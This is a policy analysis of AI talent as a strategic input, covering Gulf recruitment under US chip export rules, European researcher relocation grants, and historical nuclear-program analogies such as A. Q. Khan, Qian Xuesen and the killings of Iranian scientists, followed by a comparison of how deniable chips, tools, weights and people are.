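These rules need not stop a Gulf university from hiring a Chinese professor, because data centres mostly employ technicians and guards, and researchers use them over a network. MBZUAI still takes people trained in China, and its new graduate students include some with earlier degrees from Tsinghua. A rule about who may use the chips would matter much more. If American officials barred anyone educated in China from training models on them, Gulf developers would lose over half of the world's leading researchers as possible recruits.

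The terms made public since the US-UAE agreement of May 2025 mainly cover equipment, monitoring and ownership. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The Saudi negotiations covered levels of authorisation for access to the chips, and the United States prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres (Al Majalla, *Buying a brain*). The US State Department has linked further chips for the UAE to "demonstrable security compliance" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

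G42 has also agreed to build a system that lets American officials check whether anyone is using its chips in breach of export rules. Such a system could discourage G42 from hiring Chinese researchers, even if no rule forbids it, because the company could lose thousands of chips over one suspicious user.

The US rule of July 2026 that exempted G42 from chip licences also made it easier to share some other controlled technology with Emirati citizens. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) extends a licence exception to the Emirati government and approved companies, and covers deemed exports to Emirati nationals. But according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, G42 and its affiliate Core42 may not use that exception. The exception also does little for the foreigners on whom Emirati laboratories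 depend.

G42 may have to become a US company to keep its licence-free access to chips after April 2027. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A sale might secure the chips, but American owners would then control one of the UAE's most important employers of AI engineers and could move projects or staff to California.

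### How the Iran war affected recruitment

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at the Gulf states. The UAE suffered most. Iran launched nearly 3,000 drones and missiles at it, most of which the UAE shot down, according to AFP's *'No other option'*. The targets included data centres run by American companies.

Many foreigners left Dubai in the first weeks of the war, and bne IntelliNews' *Dubai faces expat exodus as war shatters safe-haven reputation* compared the departures to those from Hong Kong during the pandemic. Early on, a recruiter at Cooper Fitch told EnterpriseAM that no client had cancelled its hiring plans and that Saudi Arabia had seen "zero impact". But the firm's own index later showed that hiring in the Gulf had fallen 12% in March, according to MEXC, and the recruiter then thought it could drop 15% in the second quarter. By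 May the Emirati authorities were studying tax breaks and simpler procedures to bring back professionals who had left (The New Arab's *Dubai economic model under strain as Iran war shakes confidence* (2026)), which suggests that they took the losses seriously.

The universities recovered quickly. Xing said that some MBZUAI students left for a few weeks and returned. KAUST's campus was operating normally by 29 March, although KAUST's *Returning together* (2026) mentions threats against American academic institutions in the region. In August MBZUAI welcomed more than 400 new students. Some of the year's new students and faculty had probably committed before the war, so the 2027 intake will be a better test of whether the war deterred recruits.

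Most foreign residents stayed, but this is weak evidence that AI researchers would. A Syrian woman in Dubai told AFP that she had stayed, even after a pay cut, because she had "no other option". Good machine-learning researchers have many options, so the people who would be hardest to replace can leave most easily. Losing 20 of them could damage a training project more than losing hundreds of other staff.

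The UAE has found it easier to protect its hardware than its researchers. According to Cornwell and colleagues, it is revising its plan for a single five-gigawatt AI campus and will probably spread the data centres around the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. Researchers with children also need safe schools and an open airport.

### What would remain if the foreign staff left

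If its foreign researchers left, the UAE would still have its money, its data centres, any chips it owned, and the models and intellectual property from MBZUAI. It could keep running its existing models and adapt new open-weight ones. But it would lose much of the tacit knowledge needed to train the next model, and new recruits would need time to learn how the old team's systems worked.

Foreigners make up 89% of the UAE's population. A research team of 100 with the same mix would have 11 people if its foreign members left. The true number could be quite different, because AI research requires rare skills and the government favours Emiratis for some posts.

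A rough calculation suggests how many NeurIPS authors the UAE and Saudi Arabia could produce from their own citizens. The NeurIPS study traced 40% of authors and found about 1,340 with American first degrees, which implies about 3,350 in total. The United States has about 340 million people, so this is roughly one author per 100,000 people. At the same rate, the UAE's roughly one million citizens would produce ten and Saudi Arabia's 19 million would produce 190. Ten people are too few to staff a frontier developer, but 190 could be the core of one if they all worked together.

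The UAE and Saudi Arabia are both trying to train more of their own citizens. Emiratis are the largest nationality group among MBZUAI's new students, but they may still be a modest share, since the students come from more than 50 countries. Saudi Arabia aims to train 100,000 specialists in AI and related fields by 2030, according to Zalayat. Most will learn to use AI rather than to invent new methods. Saudi Arabia still has a realistic chance of replacing much of its foreign staff over a generation, but the UAE doesn't unless it gives many of its foreign staff citizenship or another reason to settle permanently.

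MBZUAI has also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where researchers are safe from Iranian missiles and don't have to move their families. The laboratory helps protect MBZUAI's research from a war in the Gulf, but it offers very little protection in a dispute with Washington because its researchers work under American law.

### Europe's relocation grants

European governments began their recruitment drive when cuts and political pressure made American universities less attractive. The European Commission launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025 with about €500 million for 2025 to 2027 (ERA Portal Austria's *Choose Europe for Science*). EU funding has since grown to nearly €900 million (European Office of Cyprus's *Choose Europe for Science*).

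Much of Europe's offer comes through the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers in every field. Its Advanced Grants for established scientists normally pay up to €2.5 million over five years. A winner who moves to Europe can request up to €2 million more for a new laboratory or team, twice the previous allowance. Science|Business reports that the EU's research commissioner requested the increase. Younger scientists who win Starting Grants, which had a 2026 budget of €705 million, can request the same extra money (ERC).

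The first results are positive but small. In June 2026 the ERC awarded €838 million in Advanced Grants to 319 researchers, 13 of whom were based outside Europe, up from four a year earlier (Times Higher Education's *Sharp rise in ERC advanced grant applications from outside Europe* (2026)). Nine of the 13 were in the United States. Seven used the relocation money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU awards €838m in research grants*. Even if each received the full €2 million, the total would be €14 million, less than 2% of the amount awarded.

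Only 9.6% of applicants for the ERC grants succeeded. A professor in Boston who wants to leave soon may not wait months for a one-in-ten chance when MBZUAI can offer a post that includes funding. The ERC's careful selection is also a strength, since independent experts choose the winners and a grant carries prestige throughout Europe.

The EU has also set aside €210 million for larger ERC "super grants", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Choose Europe*. That would fund about 30 grants at the maximum of €7 million each. Marco Seeber, who studies higher education in Norway, said the scheme had symbolic value but offered few grants, and that Europe needed to remove structural barriers (Times Higher Education's *ERC banks on new ‘super grants’ to attract top researchers*). Choose Europe also includes a pilot to attract and keep researchers in AI and six other named fields, for which the Commission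 chose the first 16 projects in April 2026 (Agence Europe's *‘Choose Europe for Science’ initiative*, 2026).

### France, Germany and the United Kingdom

EU countries and regions run 101 schemes of their own, worth at least €1 billion in total. That total overstates what they spend on newcomers, because researchers already in the EU can also apply (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU offers 101 funding schemes to attract global research talent* gives early results for four of the schemes. The table also includes the ERC winners from outside Europe.

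| Scheme | Researchers selected |
|---|---|
| Germany, Global Minds Initiative (second half of 2025) | 166 |
| France, Safe Place for Science at Aix-Marseille University | about 60 |
| Austria, APART-USA | 25 |
| ERC Advanced Grants, winners based outside Europe (2026) | 13 |
| Belgium, Vrije Universiteit Brussel | 12 |
| **Total** | **about 276** |

None of these totals separates AI from other fields. If a tenth of the researchers worked on AI, Europe would have gained about 28 AI researchers. That is fewer than one for every 100 of the roughly 3,520 authors in the latest NeurIPS sample who worked in the United States. Many schemes have not reported results and the German figure covers only six months, so the real number could be several times higher and still be small.

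In France, Aix-Marseille University opened Safe Place for Science in March 2025 for American researchers who felt threatened or hindered in their work. Two months later, President Emmanuel Macron promised €100 million for a national program, Choose France for Science. The state pays up to half the cost of a project, and the host university has to find the rest. This requirement discourages frivolous applications but favors universities that already have money.

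The United Kingdom announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund in June 2025 to bring in 60 to 80 researchers over five years. The government gives the money to selected universities and research institutes, which choose whom to hire and can cover relocation and research costs. The fund amounts to between £675,000 and £900,000 per person, or at most £180,000 a year for salary, relocation and research combined. The UK's Global Talent visa lets successful researchers work without a sponsoring employer. Because the UK takes part in the EU's research program, researchers moving there can also apply for ERC grants and the relocation money.

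### Competing with American companies

These sums are generous for a historian or a chemist, but some AI companies pay individual researchers far more. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, roughly the entire budget for the ERC's super grants. Very few people receive such offers, but most researchers at frontier AI companies would still have to take a large pay cut to become European professors.

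A relocation grant, like China's talent grants, buys little compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the full €2 million would rent 10,000 chips for about five days. European researchers can also apply for time on public supercomputers, which helps a good deal. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than eight times as many as KAUST's Shaheen III. But researchers from many fields compete for time on JUPITER, while a frontier company can give most of its compute to one model.

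The grants are therefore most likely to attract academics who want to publish freely or whose American funding has become uncertain. Some will be excellent AI researchers, but few will have recent experience training a frontier model.

Private employers probably do more to keep such people in Europe. Mistral, a French developer, trains large models, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Europe's retention rate counts a German at Google DeepMind the same as a German at Mistral. But if European governments lost access to American technology, the researcher at Google DeepMind would still work for a Californian company, and its code and chips would be in California too. The retention rate is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers Europe could call on by itself. Carnegie Endowment researchers found that Europe had become slightly more attractive to leading researchers as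 a place to work since 2022, even though ETH Zurich and Oxford had dropped out of the top 30 institutions.

### Where hedging fits

The Gulf states want their own AI capability partly because a later American government could stop the supply of chips. Zalayat identifies this risk as one reason they also continue to buy Chinese equipment and services. The Emirati economy minister, Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri, similarly compared spending on AI to spending on defence and called it "a sovereignty for every single nation".

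Zalayat calls this behaviour hedging, meaning that the Gulf states divide their business between two great powers. In nuclear policy, the term instead describes a state that has not yet decided to build a weapon. The UAE has already decided to build AI models and sells AI services, so the nuclear meaning fits only part of what it does. It fits best where the state pays to train researchers and develop its own models when buying foreign ones would be cheaper. Even then, the government also wants an industry to replace oil.

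Foreign researchers are unreliable insurance against losing a chip export licence, because the same loss could drive them away. If the United States stopped chip sales to the UAE, the installed chips would keep working for years, but researchers who had come for the newest hardware would start looking for jobs elsewhere. American staff might also need their government's permission to continue their work.

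European governments worry more generally about relying on American and Chinese suppliers for chips, cloud services and models, and the Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 promotes European alternatives. But most of Europe faces no expiry date like G42's, and its talent schemes don't favor machine-learning researchers over those in other fields, such as archaeology. Choose Europe for Science is mainly an attempt to benefit from trouble at American universities, rather than a hedge against dependence on foreign technology.

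Yet Europe may be better placed than the Gulf states to staff a frontier AI project. Many of its researchers are citizens with homes and families there, so they would have less reason to leave if Europe lost access to American chips. A European government that wanted to build a frontier model could recruit from thousands of people who already live nearby, although it would have to outbid the American companies that employ some of the best.

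## What nuclear scientists did for states that hedged

Trained scientists brought several states within a few years of a nuclear bomb, but building one also requires fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium). Historians have had decades to study who worked on each nuclear program, so the scientists' contribution is easier to judge than that of AI researchers. Governments have also tried many ways to deny other states nuclear scientists, including refusing to train them and killing them.

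### What bomb designers know

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of how much bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. They interviewed American weapons designers and compared the histories of national programs. A version of the study appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

The founders of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, expected design to be the easy part. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join because he thought putting a bomb together would be simple once there was enough plutonium. An early plan called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

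Most of the extra work was engineering. In 1944 the scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. They had to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and fire many detonators at almost exactly the same moment.

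Later programs had to solve many of the same problems even when they knew how the American bomb worked. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American implosion bomb, and Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify his request for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet its copy took five years and differed from the original design.

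These times don't show how long design alone takes, because both countries were also building the plants that made their plutonium. MacKenzie therefore declines to estimate the design time in months or years.

The American designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that a new colleague needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and given up. The United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and never more than about 80. Some designers had a motive to stress experience, since they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, but colleagues who favoured a ban agreed that experience mattered. The designers worked on advanced weapons, though, and a heavy, simple bomb leaves more room for error.

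Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in a CIA journal, that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program but probably won't stop it. That fits the Soviet and British cases, since both countries had excellent physicists who could work out for themselves what they had not learned from the Americans.

### What designers cannot do without

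Building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, employed 45,000 people at its peak, 15 times the technical staff of Los Alamos. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, assumes that a bomb needs about 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Until a state has that much, its designers can only do calculations and run tests with substitute materials.

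By 1991, Iraq's designers had produced at least five bomb designs, each better than the one before, and Iraq had bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. But Israel had bombed the reactor that might have supplied plutonium, and Iraq's uranium enrichment never reached the necessary scale. MacKenzie reports that a shortage of skilled staff held back both enrichment and design. More good engineers would therefore have helped Iraq make its own bomb material, but they would still have needed large plants that an enemy could find and bomb.

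Researchers who measure latent nuclear capability usually count such plants rather than scientists. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) separates countries that could make only laboratory amounts of fissile material from those that could make enough for at least one bomb. According to a review by Lodgaard, 23 countries stopped at one of these levels between 1939 and 2012, 13 at the lower and ten at the higher, while another ten built weapons.

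A nuclear plant without a capable team can make a country look more dangerous than it is. In 1977 General Ivan Kukoč warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it (Fuhrmann, "The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence", the book's first chapter). Yugoslavia had research reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium. But according to Levite, President Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after 1974, and they did not deliver one.

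### How states wasted their scientists

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans blames bad management for the failure of some nuclear weapons projects, including Yugoslavia's. He argues that scientists work best when political leaders respect their professional judgement and let them organise their own work. In states with weak institutions, leaders tend to interfere, and scientists lose motivation.

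Hymans starts from a surprising change in the record of 17 nuclear weapons projects:

| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| From 1970 | 10 | 3 (Iran's outcome uncertain) | about 17 years |

The difference in success is unlikely to be due to chance. If the starting date had made no difference, there would be only about a 0.6% chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successful ones. The 17-year average is much weaker evidence because it comes from just three projects, which took five years in South Africa, 18 in Pakistan and 29 in North Korea.

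The cause is harder to establish. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, the same year Hymans uses to divide earlier projects from later ones, and suppliers later tightened their export controls. Later projects therefore had to work in greater secrecy and with worse access to equipment. Hymans concludes that the treaty is not a sufficient explanation, but comparing dates cannot separate its effect from that of management.

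Several scholars who reviewed the book for *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) admired it but questioned the evidence. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam Hussein mostly left Iraq's nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani blamed their own chief for insisting on an unproven instrument and stopping colleagues from sharing information. Iraq was also short of technical staff and industry. Kampani added that Mao interfered more in China's bomb project than Saddam did in Iraq's, yet China succeeded.

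China did have Nie Rongzhen. In his summary of the book, Levite describes Nie as an organisational genius who had the freedom to run the project well. Scientists can manage a project badly, just as dictators can. The cases are consistent with a narrower claim than Hymans's, that somebody has to protect the scientists' work from disruption, whether or not the state has good institutions.

Hymans also argues that foreign help with civilian nuclear power can weaken a badly run program. Yugoslav scientists trained abroad, made contacts there and left. Fuhrmann, another reviewer, found this persuasive for Yugoslavia but struggled to think of a second example. He thought Iraq, Iran and Libya would have done better with more trained people. Training abroad probably helps a state that can offer its scientists good work when they return, but a state that can't may lose the best of them.

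### How Japan keeps its nuclear workers employed

Japan is the standard example of a state that could build nuclear weapons but keeps its nuclear workers in civilian jobs. There is some evidence that officials had the option in mind. In 1969 a foreign ministry planning group recommended that Japan not acquire nuclear weapons for the time being, but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. The recommendation was not government policy, and Japan had an ordinary reason to want nuclear power because it has very little oil or gas.

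Many of the most relevant people work for two organisations. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state research body with roughly 3,000 staff, has run research reactors and a plant at Tokai that separated plutonium from used fuel. Japan Nuclear Fuel, a company owned mainly by electricity utilities, employs about as many. It enriches uranium at Rokkasho in northern Japan, where it has also spent more than 30 years building a much larger plutonium separation plant and has postponed its completion more than 25 times. The plant has been a poor source of fuel, but it has given generations of engineers and chemists steady work in a field that would matter to a bomb project.

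Unlike Iraq in 1991, Japan already has the material. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb, the 8.6 tonnes or so inside Japan would be enough for:

8,600 kg ÷ 8 kg ≈ 1,075 bombs

Plutonium from power reactors is harder to use in weapons than the plutonium made for them, and IAEA inspectors would probably notice if Japan diverted any.

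Estimates of how quickly Japan could build a bomb vary. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear program whom Hymans quotes, estimated that any well-industrialised country could build one in less than three years, and named Japan as one that could be faster. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported on an internal Japanese government study, which estimated that a prototype warhead would take three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 billion to 300 billion yen. Hymans thinks such forecasts neglect management, but Michael Chase, one of his reviewers, notes that Hymans's own theory implies that Japan should be among the quickest to succeed.

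Several hundred engineers would be a small part of the workforce at the two organisations, but most of that workforce has never needed some of the skills for building a weapon. According to MacKenzie, reactor work teaches people to handle fissile metals and predict how neutrons behave. Shaping explosions is a separate specialty, learned in weapons laboratories, in mining or in making armour-piercing munitions. Japan would have to recruit for this elsewhere, which may be one reason it would still need years to build a weapon despite having so much plutonium.

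A hedge that relies on civilian jobs also weakens when the civilian industry declines. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its power reactors for a time, and nuclear engineering became less attractive to students. Japan will still have its plutonium in 20 years, but the government can't be as sure that it will have enough nuclear engineers.

### What A. Q. Khan took to Pakistan

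Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, did more for a nuclear program than almost any other recruit. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. Urenco enriches uranium in *centrifuges*, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Khan had access to secret centrifuge designs, partly because his employer asked him to help translate them. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts.

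Khan's list of European suppliers may have been as valuable as the designs. Pakistan could not make many of the components itself, but Khan knew which firms could, and export controls at the time did not cover everything he needed. He took charge of an enrichment plant at Kahuta, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade.

Khan had not designed centrifuges himself, so Pakistani engineers had to learn to make and run them. China reportedly also gave Pakistan a complete bomb design that it had tested. Pakistan still took several years to master implosion, according to American officials cited by MacKenzie.

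Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The Libyans bought machines, parts and a bomb design, but Dennis doubts that they had anyone who could have used them. Libya's project, which Hymans dates to 1970, ended in 2003 without a bomb. Libya gave up for political reasons, and most of Khan's deliveries came late, so the case is an imperfect test of how much expertise mattered. But Pakistan, which had a team of engineers, got far more out of the same technology.

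The Netherlands might have prevented the loss by keeping Khan away from the designs. In 1983, more than seven years after he returned to Pakistan, a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage. An appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not been properly served with the summons.

### Expelling scientists and withdrawing teachers

The United States lost one of its best rocket scientists, Qian Xuesen, to China through its own actions. Qian had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American military rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a Communist and took away his security clearance. When he then tried to leave for China, they stopped him because he knew too much. The government wanted to deport him but kept him in the country for five years, then released him in 1955 during negotiations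 over Americans held in China.

The delay was meant to let Qian's secret knowledge go out of date, and some of it probably did. But China most needed someone who understood how to organise rocket research and teach it to young engineers, and five years had not changed that. Qian became head of China's new missile research academy in 1956. Ten years later, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead at a test site.

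China also had help from the Soviet Union, which supplied missiles to copy and sent experts, so nobody can say how much later the missile would have flown without Qian. In 1960 the Soviet Union tried its own form of denial by withdrawing its experts, including two bomb designers, who left behind shredded but readable notes on implosion. By then the Soviets had trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, according to MacKenzie. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

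### Limits on training

A state can refuse to teach another country's scientists. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe the risk of "brain drain through training", in which experts pass on what they know to foreign students without leaving home. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

In December 2006, UN Security Council Resolution 1737 called on all states to prevent specialised training of Iranians in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities or to missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The resolution lapsed in 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran. Western governments say it has been back in force since September 2025, but Russia and China dispute this.

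Resolution 2270 of March 2016, on North Korea, is stricter. It requires states to prevent the training of North Koreans in subjects including nuclear engineering, advanced physics and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". A university that read the last phrase broadly would already have to refuse North Korean applicants in machine learning.

The Dutch government applied the Iranian resolution by nationality. Iranians, including those with Dutch citizenship, needed an exemption to enter certain nuclear sites or take certain master's courses. Several sued, and a court in The Hague ruled in their favour in 2010. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012. The Security Council had left states free to choose their methods, and the government had not justified treating people differently because of their nationality.

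The Netherlands can still screen students under the ruling, but the easiest method is now legally risky. Screening individuals takes more time and may miss someone like Khan, who had no suspicious record when he was hired. There is also little evidence of how much the UN limits slowed either program. North Korea had tested four nuclear devices before Resolution 2270, and Iran's universities could train many of its engineers.

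### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

The collapse of the Soviet Union created the opposite problem, because many trained weapons scientists now worked for a state that could no longer afford them. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a sister centre followed in Kyiv. The centres gave scientists and engineers research grants so that they would not sell their knowledge (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

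The best evidence on whether Western grants worked comes from a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes, which is the basis of Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, about 21% of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The share was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not.

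Ball concluded that "the programs work". If the grants caused the whole gap, they dissuaded 13 of every 100 recipients from considering such a move. But Western funders probably chose better scientists, who had better prospects in Russia anyway. A fairer comparison would be with scientists who applied and were refused, but the 25% figure covers everyone without a grant, most of whom never applied. The science centre also paid for the survey, which gave it an interest in the result.

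The survey is even less informative about the people who worried Western governments most. The Russian atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample excludes the scientists most likely to know how to build a nuclear bomb. The survey also recorded whether scientists would consider a move, which is much easier than making one.

A single specialist may make a difference. Dennis reports that Iran appears to have brought in Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, to teach how to make electronics for fast detonators. Danilenko has said that his field was making tiny diamonds with explosives. Both accounts could be partly true, since MacKenzie lists diamond production among the civilian uses of precisely shaped blasts. The American aid programs meant to keep people like him at home seem to have missed him.

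### Killing Iranian scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four people connected with Iran's nuclear program and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who later led Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment officially. In November 2020, a remote-controlled gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who Western governments believed had led Iran's past work on a bomb.

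Iran's enrichment program grew throughout the first series of killings. It had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges installed at the start of 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. But the number of centrifuges is a poor measure of the killings' effect, because several victims worked on other things. Shahriari, for example, was an expert on neutron behaviour, and any loss to research on bomb design would not show in the centrifuge count. The journalist Ronen Bergman reported Israeli claims that frightened scientists had asked to move to civilian projects, though outsiders cannot check how many did.

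Fakhrizadeh's killing may have been counterproductive. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and threatening to restrict inspections, and by April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The killing was at most one cause, because parliament was already preparing the law and the Natanz enrichment plant was attacked shortly before Iran began enriching to 60%.

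In June 2025 Israel openly killed a large group of Iranian scientists at once. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died, including Abbasi, and that their deaths had set Iran's program back by years. Such a delay is more plausible after many deaths than after one, because the victims could no longer train each other's replacements. But the estimate comes from the government that ordered the killings. Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's enrichment plants in the same two weeks, so any delay has several causes.

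Just before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. Killing scientists did not reduce that stock, and their surviving students and colleagues could still learn from whatever records remained. The killings also have a drawback that the other methods don't, because most of the victims were civilians, and a government that accepts such killings will find it hard to object when its own scientists are targeted by another state.

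### Nuclear scientists and AI researchers compared

| | Nuclear weapons scientists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | At most about 80 experienced US designers | More than 25,000 authors at one conference in 2025 |
| Secrecy | Governments classify bomb design | Companies hide their best methods, but others publish papers and models |
| Civilian demand | Good for reactor skills, poor for bomb design | Very high |
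| Training time | Five to ten years on the job | Uncertain, but Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI |
| Useful life of knowledge | Decades | Months for some facts about training, longer for research skill |
| Visibility to outsiders | Low for people, higher for their plants | High for those who publish, low for the rest |

The most important teams in AI and nuclear weapons programs may be similarly small. Zegart and Johnston found only 31 people credited on every DeepSeek paper in their original study, fewer than the good American bomb designers in the late 1980s. But a bomb laboratory that lost 14 designers might need ten years to replace them, while DeepSeek could recruit from thousands of published AI researchers in China, though the recruits would still have to learn how its systems work. Removing a few individuals would therefore do much less harm to China's AI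 capability than to a nuclear program, but it could badly damage the AI program of a Gulf state with a small team.

A state that hedges with AI researchers spends less on keeping their skills in use. Japan had to support an expensive fuel industry to maintain some of its nuclear skills, whereas companies employ AI researchers because their work is profitable. The same demand makes the researchers harder to keep, because a good one can choose among many employers abroad, while a bomb designer has few legal options there. High salaries in California already draw some AI researchers away, without any program like the science centres' grants.

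Nuclear knowledge can still be worth stealing after decades. Iran's most common centrifuge descends from a design that Khan copied in the 1970s, and Iran was still running thousands of them in 2025. Holding Qian for five years did not stop him from building up China's missile research. By contrast, an AI company that could keep a departing researcher from working for even one year would probably protect many of its current methods, though the researcher would still be good at finding new ones.

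Outsiders could sometimes detect a nuclear program when its scientists stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. This is a weaker clue in AI, because companies also stop publishing to protect their profits. Large plants were another clue, and American intelligence could follow even South Africa's small secret program in reasonable detail, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Data centres are also visible from outside, but they look the same whether they are training a frontier model or serving ordinary customers.

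The comparison between compute and fissile material has limits. A state without plutonium cannot make even a weak plutonium bomb, but a state with little compute can still train a smaller model and learn from it. Plutonium also keeps for decades, so Japan can leave its stock untouched and still have the option of building a bomb. Chips become outdated within a few years, so an AI hedge needs regular chip purchases as well as researchers.

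The analogy fails most seriously over the work people do while the state hedges. A Japanese engineer who separates plutonium for reactor fuel has never built a bomb, and inspectors can check that the plutonium stays in civilian use. But an AI researcher who trains commercial models is already doing most of what a state would want in a crisis. An AI hedge may therefore be much closer to the finished capability than Japan's nuclear hedge is. Foreign governments would also find it harder to limit, because they could not ask the state to give up the dangerous work and keep the rest.

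## Whether researchers are the hardest input to deny

Researchers are harder to deny than chips or chipmaking machines, and published ideas are harder still. But what researchers can build depends on compute, and Chinese developers have much less of it than American ones. AI systems are also starting to do AI research, so a developer with enough chips can use them in place of researchers for some of the work.

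### Five tests

Suppose a government, the denier, wants to keep an input from another state. Five questions help to predict how well this will work:

- Does the denier control a *chokepoint*, a step in the supply that the other state can't avoid?
- Does what the state already has remain useful after a cut-off?
- How long would the state take to replace the lost supply?
- Can the denier see evasion?
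- What does denial cost the denier?

The table gives rough answers for the case with the most evidence, the effort by the United States and its allies to deny inputs to China. *Model weights* are a model's trained parameters.

| Input | Chokepoint | Existing stock | Time to replace | Visibility of evasion | Cost to the denier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong | Works for years but falls behind | Several years | Medium | High: lost sales and a protected market for Huawei |
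| Chip-making tools | Very strong for EUV | Works for many years with parts and repairs | A decade or more for EUV | Good: the machines are few and large | Medium: lost sales and disputes with allies |
| Model weights | Strong for secret models, none for open-weight ones | Works indefinitely but falls behind | Months for a similar open-weight model | Poor: a copy is just a file | Low for secret models, high for a ban on open ones |
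| Published algorithms | None | Works indefinitely | No need to replace them | Very poor | Very high: researchers would have to stop publishing |
| People | Weak against a country with good universities | Useful as long as they can practise | Five years or more to train, less to hire | Fair for job moves, poor for know-how | High: lost students and staff |

### Chips and chip-making tools

Chip-making tools are the easiest of the five inputs to deny. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, and Somala and Bye think China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The main weakness of a ban on new machines is that it doesn't disable old ones, so SMIC can keep making Huawei's chips on the equipment it has.

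Chips are somewhat harder to deny because Huawei makes its own, but its flagship AI chip for 2026 has half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total compute. Huawei plans to compensate by connecting up to 8,192 chips in one system, but chips far apart in such a system communicate more slowly than those close together.

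Imported chips keep working after a cut-off, but they soon make up a much smaller share of the world's compute. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. If that continues, a stock equal to 10% of the world's annual additions today would equal only 1.6% of annual additions in two years:

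10% ÷ 2.5² = 1.6%

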